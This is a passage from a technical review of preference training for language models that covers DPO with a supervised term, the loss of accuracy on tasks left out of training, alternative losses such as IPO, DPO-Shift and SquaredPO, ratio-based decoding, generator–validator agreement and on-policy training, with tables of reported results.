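The model first went through SFT on 862 examples, including prose answers, tool calls and routing labels. Yuan then trained it on 549 preference pairs with DPO and a supervised term, with beta and $\lambda$ both at 0.5. In 378 of the pairs, the preferred response was a long analysis and the rejected one was a shortened copy without its numbers, dates and section references. In the other 171, the preferred response called the right software tool and the rejected one called a wrong tool with the same arguments. Training updated only small adapters containing 0.034% of the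 model's parameters, and ran for 180 steps with each of eight random seeds.

Both parts of this loss average over tokens, so the lengths cancel and $\lambda$ can be compared directly with $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The supervised push on the preferred response started at 0.5, against 0.25 for DPO. When the margin $m$ reached 7, the supervised push was about a thousand times as strong as DPO's.

Each test had 160 questions, and the model answered with greedy decoding. The table gives the average accuracy over the eight seeds.

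| Task | Required answer | Training pairs of this kind | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | company, section and filing date in JSON, a structured text format | 0 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Tool call | tool name and arguments in JSON | 171 | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Routing | one of five fixed labels | 0 | 93.8% | 63.6% |

Before the main run, Yuan had committed to counting a task as preserved only if the data could rule out a change of more than 5 points. Extraction met this standard, the tool-call task narrowly missed it, and routing failed with every seed. Routing had no pairs of its own, but neither did extraction, so this does not explain the routing result. Yuan suggests that routing did worse because its short labels look least like the long analyses that made up most of the pairs, but three tasks are too few to confirm this.

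Almost nothing in the training measurements indicated a 30-point loss. The margin reached about 7 on the training pairs and was nearly as large on held-out pairs. The log-probability of the preferred responses hardly changed, ending 0.05 nats per token higher, while that of the rejected responses fell by 14.2. This fall accounted for more than 96% of the margin at every checkpoint.

Much of that percentage follows from arithmetic rather than from the choice of loss. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so a response that starts at −1 nat per token can gain at most 1 nat per token, which adds 0.5 to the margin when beta is 0.5. At least 93% of a margin of 7 would therefore have to come from the rejected response under any loss. The flat line for the preferred responses is more informative, and it is what one would expect if the supervised term was working.

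Routing accuracy dropped to 85.2% after 20 steps, reached a low of 58.7% around a margin of 3 and then recovered slightly. At the low point, 19.6% of the outputs were made-up labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end this share had dropped to 10.6%, while the share of outputs with a valid but wrong label had kept rising, to 25.8%. Final accuracy ranged from 48.8% to 76.9% depending on the seed.

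The log-probability of the correct answers fell by 0.15 nats per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. The tasks with larger falls lost more accuracy, but the size of the fall was a poor guide to how much they lost. The fall for routing was only 1.4 times that for tool calls, while the loss in accuracy was more than eight times as large.

At a margin of 3, strict scoring also made extraction appear to collapse, marking only 61.6% of answers correct on average over the seeds. With one seed, 69 of the 72 failures had the right content but gave a section as "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". Accepting both forms raised the average to 98.8%. Yuan found the mismatch in a pilot run and set the new scoring rule before the main experiment. The new rule is right for measuring what the model knows. If another program needs the exact text "Item 1", those outputs are real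 failures, and the developer should count them separately.

The study did not include a run with $\lambda = 0$, so we can't tell whether the supervised term caused some of the damage to routing, prevented worse damage or made no difference. The term kept pushing the model towards long analyses after DPO's push had faded, but it may also have preserved the model's general writing ability.

The margins also depended on the numerical format. Yuan trained and tested with the base model compressed to 4 bits per parameter. When the same adapters ran on the uncompressed model, the margin was about 3 instead of 7. A rule such as "stop at a margin of 3" therefore doesn't carry over between setups.

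Im and colleagues looked for wider damage with seven multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. With the supervised term, the average score rose by 3.9 points for Mistral and fell by 4.9 for OLMo. It rose by 0.5 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct even though the quality of that model's written answers had collapsed, so a model can fail in this way without its multiple-choice scores falling.

### One combined loss or two stages

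Developers can also run SFT before DPO. This gives DPO a better reference model but, unlike a combined loss, does nothing to stop DPO from making the preferred responses less likely again.

In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) compared SFT, DPO and the two in sequence, but did not test a combined loss. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

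| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO only | 89.46% |
| SFT only | 89.87% |
| 3 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| 9 epochs of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The results span only 0.6 points, with one run each. They are so close because the task has only two possible labels. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the scores of the correct and incorrect labels, the SFT loss is $-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$. The DPO loss that Feng and Yang give has no reference model, and on this task it becomes $-\log\sigma(\beta(s^+-s^-))$. The two losses would be identical with beta at 1, and with their value of 0.2 both still decrease as $s^+-s^-$ grows. The task also has no third answer that could gain the lost probability, as "Sydney" did in the Canberra example, so the experiment cannot show a gap between ranking and generation.

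Their second task did involve free generation. The model continued Shakespeare's sonnets from the first three lines, and the score measured overlap with the original text. DPO after SFT improved the score by 0.19, by 0.28 or not at all, depending on how they built the pairs. The score of a single SFT model varied about as much between random seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter vision-language model on pairs from other models, using plain DPO, a combined loss of DPO and a supervised term, and SFT followed by DPO. The two-stage run was the most stable, with the lowest final loss and the highest reward accuracy. But both measures are relative to the reference model, and the two-stage run had a different one, so the comparison does not show which model writes better. In the combined run, beta and the supervised weight were both 0.001 and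 the supervised loss was not averaged over tokens. The supervised push was therefore twice as strong as DPO's at the start of training, which is much more than a light correction.

*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) reports an experiment that alternated between SFT and DPO, with the data for each split into four parts. One of its two scores was 5.28 after the first SFT part and 7.03 after the first DPO part, then 5.06, 11.27, 8.94, 12.94, 8.44 and 8.24 as the training continued to alternate. The score fell with every return to SFT, which the paper takes as a sign that the two objectives conflict. However, it also fell slightly after the last DPO part, although the first three had raised it. SFT and DPO also used different data, so the drops after SFT may have come from the examples rather than the loss.

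The best evidence from free generation is still the 2024 experiment by Pang, Yuan and colleagues on grade-school maths, where the combined loss clearly beat SFT followed by DPO. The model had written the preferred solutions itself and their final answers were correct, so they were worth imitating. When the pairs come from other models, a sensible order is to run SFT first, check what the model writes, and add the supervised term to DPO only if DPO then makes the preferred behaviour rarer.

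### Less varied output

The supervised term can stop the model from generating good responses that are not in the dataset. In the three-response example of Yin and colleagues, the third response appears in no pair, and minimising the SFT loss reduces its probability to zero even if it is as good as the preferred one. If a prompt has two preferred responses that are equally common in the data, the SFT loss is lowest when each has a probability of 0.5. Datasets with several preferred responses per prompt therefore reduce the problem.

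Measuring accuracy with a single answer per problem can miss a loss of variety. One model might have a 30% chance of solving each problem in a set on any attempt, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The second is twice as accurate with one attempt per problem. With 20 attempts, the first solves about 99.9% of the problems at least once, and the second still solves 60%. A developer who plans to sample many answers and pick the best, or to use the samples for further training, would be better off with the first model.

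### Choosing lambda by free generation

The search needs a few trained models and a fixed set of prompts. Since the useful range of $\lambda$ depends on the setup, it is easier to choose $r$, the ratio of the supervised push to DPO's at the start of training, and convert it to $\lambda$. The conversion is $\lambda=r\beta/2$ if the software uses the total log-probability of the response, and $\lambda=r\beta n/2$ if it averages over the response's $n$ tokens.

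1. Check in the code whether each part of the loss averages over tokens, and find the median length of the preferred responses.
2. Choose ratios such as 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3. With beta at 0.1 and an average over 200 tokens, these correspond to $\lambda$ values of 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and 30.
3. Add a run with $\lambda$ at zero and a run with SFT on the preferred responses alone.
4. Collect three sets of prompts that are not in the training data. One should resemble the preference pairs, one should cover other tasks the model must still perform, and one should stay unused until the end.
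5. Generate from several checkpoints of each run, with the decoding settings the model will use later. Sample more than once per prompt if variety matters.
6. Record how often the preferred behaviour appears, how often the format is wrong, how many different good answers the samples contain, and the accuracy on each of the other tasks. Read some of the failures before trusting the scores.
7. Repeat the best run and the run with $\lambda$ at zero with new seeds, then compare them on the unused prompts.

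The new seeds matter because a single run can be misleading. In Yuan's study, the final routing accuracy had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between seeds, so single runs of two equally good weights would typically differ by several points. Testing on a limited number of prompts adds more noise. If two models get different results on 30% of 500 prompts, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

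The run with SFT alone shows whether the preferred responses are good targets. If the resulting model writes worse answers than the starting model, the developer should replace the preferred responses or keep $\lambda$ very small. If it does as well as the models from every combined run, training on the rejected responses is not improving the answers.

Log-probabilities help explain the results but should not be the measure of success. If the preferred responses become more likely as $\lambda$ rises but the behaviour does not become more common, a larger weight is unlikely to help. Shi and colleagues found that pushing the likelihood too high can make the output worse. If the behaviour improves on prompts like those in the pairs but performance on other tasks declines, the developer can lower $\lambda$ or add correct answers from those tasks to the supervised term. When several weights work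 equally well, the smallest is the safer choice because it moves the model least towards the exact wording of the dataset.

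## Choosing a different loss or decoding rule

Instead of adding a supervised term to the preference loss, a developer can change the loss itself, the way training follows its gradient, or the rule for choosing tokens from the finished model. Several published remedies keep the probability of preferred responses higher than DPO does, but only some improve what the model writes.

### Judging a loss by win rate

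In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue that developers should judge every preference method by its win rate. They start from two conditions on any score for a model. First, when there is one prompt and the model and its opponent each have a single fixed response, the score must rise with the probability that raters prefer the model's response. Second, if a model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, its score must be 0.7 times the score for always answering A plus 0.3 times the score for always answering B. The same weighting must apply to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

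Every model is a mixture of fixed responses, so the only scores that meet these conditions are averages of an increasing function of the preference probability, taken over prompts and over responses sampled from both models. If the function leaves the probability unchanged, the average is the ordinary win rate. Ranking accuracy violates the mixture condition because it gives a pair full weight even if the model would almost never write either response.

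The mixture condition is the most questionable one because it treats quality as an average, so giving a dangerous answer once in a thousand samples barely lowers a model's score. A developer who cannot accept even rare dangerous answers needs another measure as well. The argument also concerns only what preference data can support, but whether an answer to a maths problem is correct does not depend on what raters prefer.

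The DPO loss can conflict with the win rate even under favorable conditions. In a counterexample by Zhang and Ranganath, a prompt has three possible responses. Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model they prefer A to C 93% of the time. The reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Each comparison uses a fresh sample from the trained model and one from the reference model, so outdated data cannot be the cause of the conflict.

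| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of B | 0.6 | 0.001 |
| Probability of C | 0.3 | 0.199 |
| DPO loss, as published | 0.51 | 0.78 |
| Win rate over the reference model, as published | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| DPO loss, recalculated with beta at 1 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Win rate over the reference model, recalculated | 0.51 | 0.78 |

The published figures do not follow from the stated probabilities. The recalculated win rates equal the published losses, so some numbers in the paper may be mixed up. Either way, P has the better loss but Q has the better win rate.

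A wins 87% of comparisons against a sample from the reference model, B wins 50% and C wins 41%, counting a tie as half a win. Model Q therefore wins 0.8 × 0.87 + 0.001 × 0.50 + 0.199 × 0.41 = 0.78 of its comparisons, and P wins 0.1 × 0.87 + 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.41 = 0.51.

The loss compares the raters' preference probability for each pair with the probability implied by the model's reward margin. Q has reduced B to a five-hundredth of its reference probability, which implies a 0.4% chance that raters prefer B to C. The true figure is 60%. Comparisons between B and C are only a tenth of the total, but they account for 0.33 of Q's loss of 0.86. They hardly affect Q's win rate, because C is nearly as good as B.

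The loss also penalizes Q for being too confident that A beats B. Q's margin implies a probability of 99.97%, while raters put it at 90%. This penalty is larger than the one P receives for implying 45%, even though P wrongly favors B.

The best model under DPO is still the one that reinforcement learning with the KL penalty aims for, but the DPO loss does not correctly rank the models along the way. In another example by Zhang and Ranganath, the model with the better DPO loss (0.59 against 0.64) has a slightly lower win rate and has moved further from the reference model. They recommend choosing DPO checkpoints by win rate instead of loss.

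SFT on the better of two samples is limited in a different way. The trained model's win rate over the starting model is exactly 0.5 plus twice the variance, across the starting model's responses, in how often each one wins. In the three-response example, this win rate is 0.53, while a model that always answered A would reach 0.87.

Training directly for win rate worked unreliably in practice. Zhang and Ranganath trained Pythia-2.8B this way with many settings, and on HH-RLHF the win rates over the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%. Even replacing the learned reward with a perfect judge did not reliably help. The reduction in a run's own training loss predicted its win rate better than the choice of objective did.

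### Limiting or fixing the margin

The DPO loss keeps falling as the reward margin grows, so a pair with a single label never stops asking for a larger gap. IPO replaces this with a target:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

IPO addresses margins that grow without limit by setting a target for how much the gap between the two responses should change. With beta at 0.1, the target is a change of 5 nats. Beyond that point, the gradient reverses and narrows the gap.

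IPO's fixed target does not address likelihood displacement, because it applies only to the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. With a target of 5 nats, the loss on a pair is zero even if the preferred response falls by 10 nats and the rejected one by 15. Razin and colleagues observed displacement under IPO, and Shi and colleagues found that very wide gaps still coincided with worse output when the target was fixed.

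Cal-DPO, a loss from 2024, combines a preference loss with a separate squared penalty for each response. The penalties pull the preferred response's log-ratio towards a positive target and the rejected one's towards a negative target. With targets of +5 and −5 nats, the same falls of 10 and 15 nats would leave the preferred response's log-ratio 15 nats below its target, so the loss would put a large penalty on this displacement.

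The target may be impossible to reach for a short answer, though. "Canberra" had a reference probability of 0.10, so its log-probability can rise by at most 2.3 nats. A long text can reach the target easily, but raising a paragraph's log-probability from −100 to −95 nats has no visible effect on sampling.

### Pushing less on the rejected response

When the rejected response drags the preferred one down through shared parameters, a developer can weaken the downward push. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor $f$ between 0 and 1:

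$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-f\,\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

The expression in brackets equals $f$ times the usual margin plus $(1-f)$ times the preferred response's implicit reward. The second part adds a small incentive to raise the preferred response's probability, much like a supervised term that fades as the model learns the pair. An opening that both responses share now keeps a weight of $(1-f)\beta$ instead of cancelling completely.

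In the earlier pair with $g^+=(1,0)$ and $g^-=(2,1)$, the preferred response's log-probability changes in proportion to $1-2f$ and the gap in proportion to $3f-1$. Under DPO, where $f=1$, the preferred response's log-probability falls by 1 unit and the gap grows by 2. At $f=0.5$ the log-probability doesn't change, but the gap grows by only 0.5. At $f=0.95$ the log-probability still falls by 0.9, so a factor close to 1 barely helps the worst pairs.

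Yang and colleagues prove that this trade-off applies to a single training step whenever the two gradients point in similar directions. On the UltraFeedback test set, the gradients had a positive inner product for 71.4% of pairs. Factors above 1 are risky, as Llama 3 8B soon produced unreadable text when trained with $f=1.05$.

The likelihood results are much stronger than the generation results. At $f=0.95$, perplexity on the preferred test responses was 4.5, compared with 19.0 under DPO. That is a gain of about 1.4 nats per token. MT-Bench, where GPT-4o graded freely generated answers from 1 to 10, did not reflect it:

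| Training | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| DPO | 6.51 | 6.88 |
| $f=0.5$ | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| $f=0.9$ | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| $f=0.95$ | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| $f$ rising from 0.95 to 1 | 6.52 | 7.04 |

Yang and colleagues tried sixteen settings of DPO-Shift on each model. Seven beat DPO for Llama and three for Qwen, by at most 0.23 points on a test of 80 questions. DPO-Shift also beat DPO in a direct comparison when $f$ was close to 1, but the judge was given the dataset's preferred response and scored answers on closeness to it as well as on quality. The result therefore partly measures imitation of the preferred responses.

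### Replacing the KL divergence

A broader family of losses comes from changing the penalty that DPO inherits from reinforcement learning. For a response with probability ratio $t=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, an f-divergence averages some function $f(t)$ over the reference model's responses. (This $f$ has nothing to do with the factor in DPO-Shift.) The KL divergence uses $f(t)=t\log t$. Writing $t^+$ and $t^-$ for the ratios of the two responses, the resulting loss is

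$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t^+)-\beta f'(t^-)\big).$$

For the KL divergence, $f'(t)=\log t+1$. The two ones cancel, which leaves DPO.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* shows that the derivation works if $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero, even if $f$ is not convex. To resist displacement, $f$ must also have its minimum at $t\ge1$.

The reason for the second condition is that the same preference loss on pairs can be derived from a problem whose penalty covers every response the model could give or from one whose penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, which is likely when a prompt has only two responses in the data, the best solution to the restricted problem gives each response in the dataset no more than $c$ times its reference probability,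 where $f$ has its minimum at $c\le1$. For $t\log t$, the minimum is at $1/e$, so the preferred response would lose at least 63% of its probability. With a minimum at 1, this bound no longer forces the probability below its reference value.

The condition is necessary but has not been proven sufficient. The paper's own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, so $f'(t)=(\log t)/t$. It behaves like DPO with a separate beta of $\beta/t$ for each response. If the preferred response falls to a tenth of its reference probability, its effective beta becomes ten times as large, and any further fall is penalized more heavily.

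The same factor acts on the rejected response. With beta at 0.1, lowering the rejected response's log-probability by 3 nats gives a margin of 6, whereas DPO would need a drop of 60 nats. Training on the pair then practically stops. For the preferred response, $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t=e$, so the loss would raise "Canberra" from 0.10 to at most 0.27. The model that answers "Canberra" only 1% of the time still has a SquaredPO loss of almost zero, because the probability of its rejected answer has fallen so far. The main protection against this outcome is that training on the pair nearly stops before the rejected answer falls that far.

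The experiments fit this reading. The paper trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries, and GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model:

| Epochs of training | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline, but the model trained with it never did clearly better than the starting model. Preferred responses still became less likely, though by much less than under DPO. Of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 99.6% became less likely in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

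After one epoch, the two losses scored about the same on general benchmarks, with 29.6% for DPO and 29.2% for SquaredPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. At that point only the likelihoods had improved. The experiments used standard DPO settings, so tuning them for SquaredPO might change the comparison.

### Training with the gradient from a nearby point

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng et al., 2026) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the parameters are updated. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the parameters a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient at that point and uses it to update the original parameters. This favours solutions around which the loss stays low. The paper's version, logits-SAM, makes the temporary shift only in the output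 layer and adds 2–3% to training time.

The target is the squeezing effect, in which pushing an unlikely response down feeds the most likely one. Luo and colleagues follow the difference between the model's predicted probabilities and the label. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $\lambda$, each step multiplies that difference by roughly

$$1-\eta\mu\left(\lambda+\tilde\rho\,\lambda^2\right),$$

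where $\eta$ is the step size, $\mu$ is the squared length of the hidden embedding and $\tilde\rho$ is a rescaled $\rho$. Pushing a response down corresponds to a negative $\eta$, so the difference grows, and it grows fastest where the curvature is high. With $\eta\mu=-0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, it grows by 5% per step. A $\tilde\rho$ of −0.4 reduces that to 4%. Standard software uses a positive step size and reverses the sign of the loss instead, so $\rho$ is positive in practice.

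This theory assumes that the hidden embedding stays fixed. Razin and colleagues proved that, under this assumption, DPO cannot lower the probability of a one-token preferred response. The theory therefore explains how SAM weakens squeezing better than it explains why preferred responses become less likely in real models. Still, when Luo and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, SAM raised the log-probabilities of preferred responses and kept the models' most confident responses from becoming more likely.

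Generation improved too:

| Measure | DPO | DPO with logits-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, win rate over the SFT model | 70.5% | 72.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, win rate over the preferred responses | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Pythia-2.8B on Reddit summaries, win rate over the SFT model | 84.2% | 89.6% |
| Mistral-7B, AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 13.1% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B, Arena-Hard | 19.0% | 23.1% |
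| Gemma-2B-IT, refusals on test prompts | 70.8% | 75.4% |

The Pythia rows report results for the best $\rho$ tested. At ten times that value, the win rate over the SFT model on HH-RLHF fell to 68.5%, lower than plain DPO's.

The refusal experiment repeats the one by Razin and colleagues, but plain DPO reduced refusals far less this time. On the training prompts, they fell from 80.5% to 77.0%, compared with a fall to 54.8% in the original experiment. The test percentages are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, in which case SAM produced three more refusals than DPO. Combining SAM with filtering by CHES score produced a larger gain, raising test refusals from 78.5% to 87.7%.

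### Choosing tokens by what training changed

Training can teach a model a preference that ordinary sampling does not express. As the calculation of ideal ranking accuracy showed, even perfect DPO training may not overcome a strong bias in the reference model. If the reference model favours the worse of two responses by 20 nats and training shifts the gap by 10 nats towards the better one, the trained model still favours the worse response by 10 nats. Ordinary sampling uses the trained model's probabilities, which include the reference model's bias. Anyone who has both models can recover the learned preference by subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities from the trained model's.

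Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Aware Decoding*, do this at every token. Their rule picks the token with the highest ratio of DPO probability to SFT probability. It considers only plausible tokens, which are those with at least a tenth of the DPO probability of the most likely token. In an invented example, the answers have these probabilities:

| Token | SFT model | DPO model | Ratio | Plausible |
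|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | yes |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | yes |
| Melbourne | 0.09999 | 0.099 | 0.99 | yes |
| a stray symbol | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 100 | no |

Greedy decoding outputs "Sydney", while the ratio rule outputs "Canberra". Without the plausibility test, the ratio rule would output the stray symbol, because a tiny absolute change in a rare token's probability can produce a huge ratio.

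The rule addresses a bias left over from the reference model, but it does not repair displacement. In the original Canberra example, only "Sydney" gained probability, so it also has the highest ratio. When training has moved probability to a bad response outside the pairs, this rule favours that response even more strongly.

Berdoz and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding from the same DPO model:

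| Model and training data | Judge | Win rate over greedy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, Skywork | reward model | 72% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | GPT-4 | 76% |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | people | 58.7% |
| Qwen 0.6B, Nectar | reward model | 84% |
| Qwen 0.6B, Nectar | GPT-4 | 44% |
| OLMo-2-7B-DPO, as released | GPT-4 Turbo | 71.5% |
| OLMo-2-13B-DPO, as released | GPT-4 Turbo | 75.2% |

All these results are on freely generated text and involve no further training. People preferred the new outputs, but by a smaller majority than either automatic judge did. For the smallest model on Nectar, the reward model and GPT-4 even disagreed on whether the new outputs were better.

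Two of their other experiments support the explanation. Replacing the SFT model in the ratio with a generic smaller model sharply lowered reward scores, so the comparison with the model's own starting point matters. Raising beta, which keeps a DPO model closer to its reference, reduced quality least under the ratio rule. Results on models trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, were mixed.

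The rule runs two models for every token, which roughly doubles the compute needed for generation. It beat most alternatives that use similar compute, such as sampling two answers and keeping the one a reward model scores higher. A developer who has kept the SFT checkpoint can try it in an afternoon, and a clear improvement suggests that the model has learned the preference but that tendencies carried over from the reference model are masking it.

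### When a model rejects its own answers

A model can also indicate a preference by answering whether a proposed answer is correct. Researchers call a model a generator when it writes an answer and a validator when it responds "Yes" or "No" to a proposed one, and the two results often conflict. Gemma-2-2B answers "Yes" when asked whether a poodle is a mammal, but it gives "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of". It also completes "Olives are a kind of" with "fruit" but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit.

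*RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures this generator–validator gap by correlating the log-odds of generating a candidate answer's first token with the validator's log-odds of "Yes", over all candidates. Its main method trains the validator to rank answers as the generator does. A variant, V2G, trains the generator to rank answers as the validator does.

The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on word categories, such as "a poodle is a mammal", and on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The answer score is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank among all possible next tokens, scaled so that 100 means the correct answer is always the most likely token.

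| Training | Categories, correlation | Categories, answer score | TriviaQA, correlation | TriviaQA, answer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 52.8 |
| SFT | 86.7 | 72.7 | 18.4 | 59.3 |
| RankAlign | 94.2 | 22.1 | 56.8 | 9.6 |
| RankAlign-V2G | 87.1 | 43.1 | 29.9 | 17.0 |

RankAlign produced the best agreement between generator and validator on both tasks, but on TriviaQA it made the correct answer far less likely to come first. Agreement can rise because both improve or because one changes to match the other. V2G improved the answers on the category task but worsened them on TriviaQA. SFT did little to improve the correlation on TriviaQA but gave the best answers on both tasks.

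A perfect correlation between the generator's and validator's scores may also be the wrong goal. If "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct answers to a question, a validator should accept both, but a generator will write the common term more often. Training the generator to match the validator's scores directly would penalize it for following ordinary word frequency.

Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, correct for frequency before training. They imagine a consistent speaker that is unsure which answers are correct but never gives one it believes to be wrong. Let $p_V(y)$ be the probability the speaker assigns to $y$ being correct, $p_G(y)$ the probability that it says $y$ when asked for a correct answer, and $p_{G'}(y)$ the probability that it says $y$ when asked for an incorrect one.

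The speaker says $y$ as a correct answer only when it believes $y$, so $p_G(y)$ is $p_V(y)$ times the average chance of choosing $y$ among the answers it then accepts. Likewise, $p_{G'}(y)$ is $1-p_V(y)$ times the average chance of choosing $y$ among the answers it rejects. If those two chances are about equal, because both mostly reflect how common $y$ is, they cancel in the ratio:

$$\log\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)}\approx\log p_G(y)-\log p_{G'}(y).$$

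The right-hand side is the corrected generator score. Suppose a model asked for a noble gas assigns probabilities of 0.4 to "helium", 0.01 to "hydrogen" and 0.0004 to "oganesson". Asked for something that is not a noble gas, it assigns them probabilities of 0.004, 0.2 and 0.000004. When the model is asked for a noble gas, the wrong answer "hydrogen" is 25 times as likely as "oganesson". The corrected scores are 4.6 for both noble gases and −3.0 for hydrogen.

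Real models are not consistent speakers and are rarely trained on requests for wrong answers, so $p_{G'}$ is the least reliable part of the estimate. A version that takes less compute subtracts the log-probability that the model assigns to the answer when given no prompt.

The training method, FLORA, applies a DPO-like loss to the corrected scores of response pairs and uses the validator to determine which response should rank higher. It adds SFT on responses known to be correct and on the correct "Yes" or "No" answers. Rodriguez and colleagues tested it on taxonomic knowledge, instruction following and code. Compared with the strongest earlier method, it raised the generator–validator correlation by up to 27 points and the generator's AUROC (the chance that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one) by up to 7.3.

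Both figures come from scoring supplied responses, so they are evidence of better ranking, not better free generation. The correction widens the gap between the two, because sampling uses $p_G$ alone. A model with a perfect AUROC on corrected scores could give "oganesson" and "helium" the same score and still write "oganesson" once in 2,500 samples. A developer could use the better ranking by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest corrected score, or could check whether the SFT part of training has made correct answers more frequent.

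## Training on responses the model itself generates

Changing the loss does not change which responses the dataset contains. If the model generates a bad response that appears in no pair, a preference loss does not directly lower that response's probability. A developer can fix this by sampling responses from the model during training, having a judge compare them, and training on the resulting pairs.

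### What fixed pairs leave open

The two trained models in the Canberra example had the same DPO loss but gave different answers. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* proves that this can happen even when the loss is perfectly minimised. If one model minimises the loss, so does any model that multiplies the probabilities of all the dataset's responses to a prompt by the same factor and divides the remaining probability among other responses in any way.

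Good responses can be missing from the data too. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* that a DPO step does not change the probability of a good response that appears in no pair. The proof assumes that training can adjust each response's probability separately. In a real network, responses share parameters, so training on some changes the probabilities of others, but the loss does not control whether those changes are good or bad.

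On-policy data consists of samples from the model being trained, so a response appears in the pairs about as often as the model writes it. The errors that the judge compares most often are therefore the model's most common current errors.

### One round of training

Each round has the same steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score them with a reward model, another language model or a program that checks answers. The best response becomes the preferred one and the worst becomes the rejected one. If all the scores are equal, skip the prompt.
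3. Update the model on these pairs with DPO or a similar loss.
4. Sample again from the updated model.

Suppose that after training on the original pair, the model answers "Sydney" 99% of the time. The developer draws eight samples per round. Whenever the samples include both "Canberra" and "Sydney", the judge prefers "Canberra", and the update raises the score of "Canberra" by 2 and lowers the score of "Sydney" by 2. The table gives the probabilities before each update.

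| Updates so far | Canberra | Melbourne | Sydney | Chance that eight samples give a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 8% |
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.0005 | 0.644 | 97% |
| 2 | 0.968 | 0.0002 | 0.032 | 23% |

"Sydney" gained probability because it was in no pair, and it loses that probability once it becomes the rejected response. If another wrong answer became common, it would appear in the samples and become the rejected response too. The low figure in the first row could still be a problem, because the model can learn from "Canberra" only if it generates that answer.

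Training methods differ in how often they generate new responses. Offline DPO uses the same pairs throughout. Iterative DPO trains on a full set of pairs before generating another, while online DPO generates new responses for every batch. Even online training is often slightly off-policy. *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse* (2026) points out that developers usually generate samples with separate, faster software, which does not exactly reproduce the model in training.

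### Better writing with worse ranking

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison of ranking and generation under the two kinds of training. It used four public datasets covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and comparisons of chatbots. A preference model with 11 billion parameters relabelled all the pairs of responses in place of human raters.

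Tang and colleagues trained the offline models directly on those pairs. For the online models, they first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and then used it to label the models' own samples, so online training had no extra human judgements to learn from. Both groups were T5 models with 770 million parameters, trained with the IPO loss. The large preference model compared their outputs with those of a strong baseline.

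The online models generally had higher win rates than the offline models at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. The best online win rate was also higher on all four datasets, even though Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs and only one for the online runs.

The offline models wrote worse responses but were better at ranking. On the pairs in the preference dataset, they reached a reward accuracy of 60% to 70%, while the online models stayed at around 50% or below. Among the offline runs, reward accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

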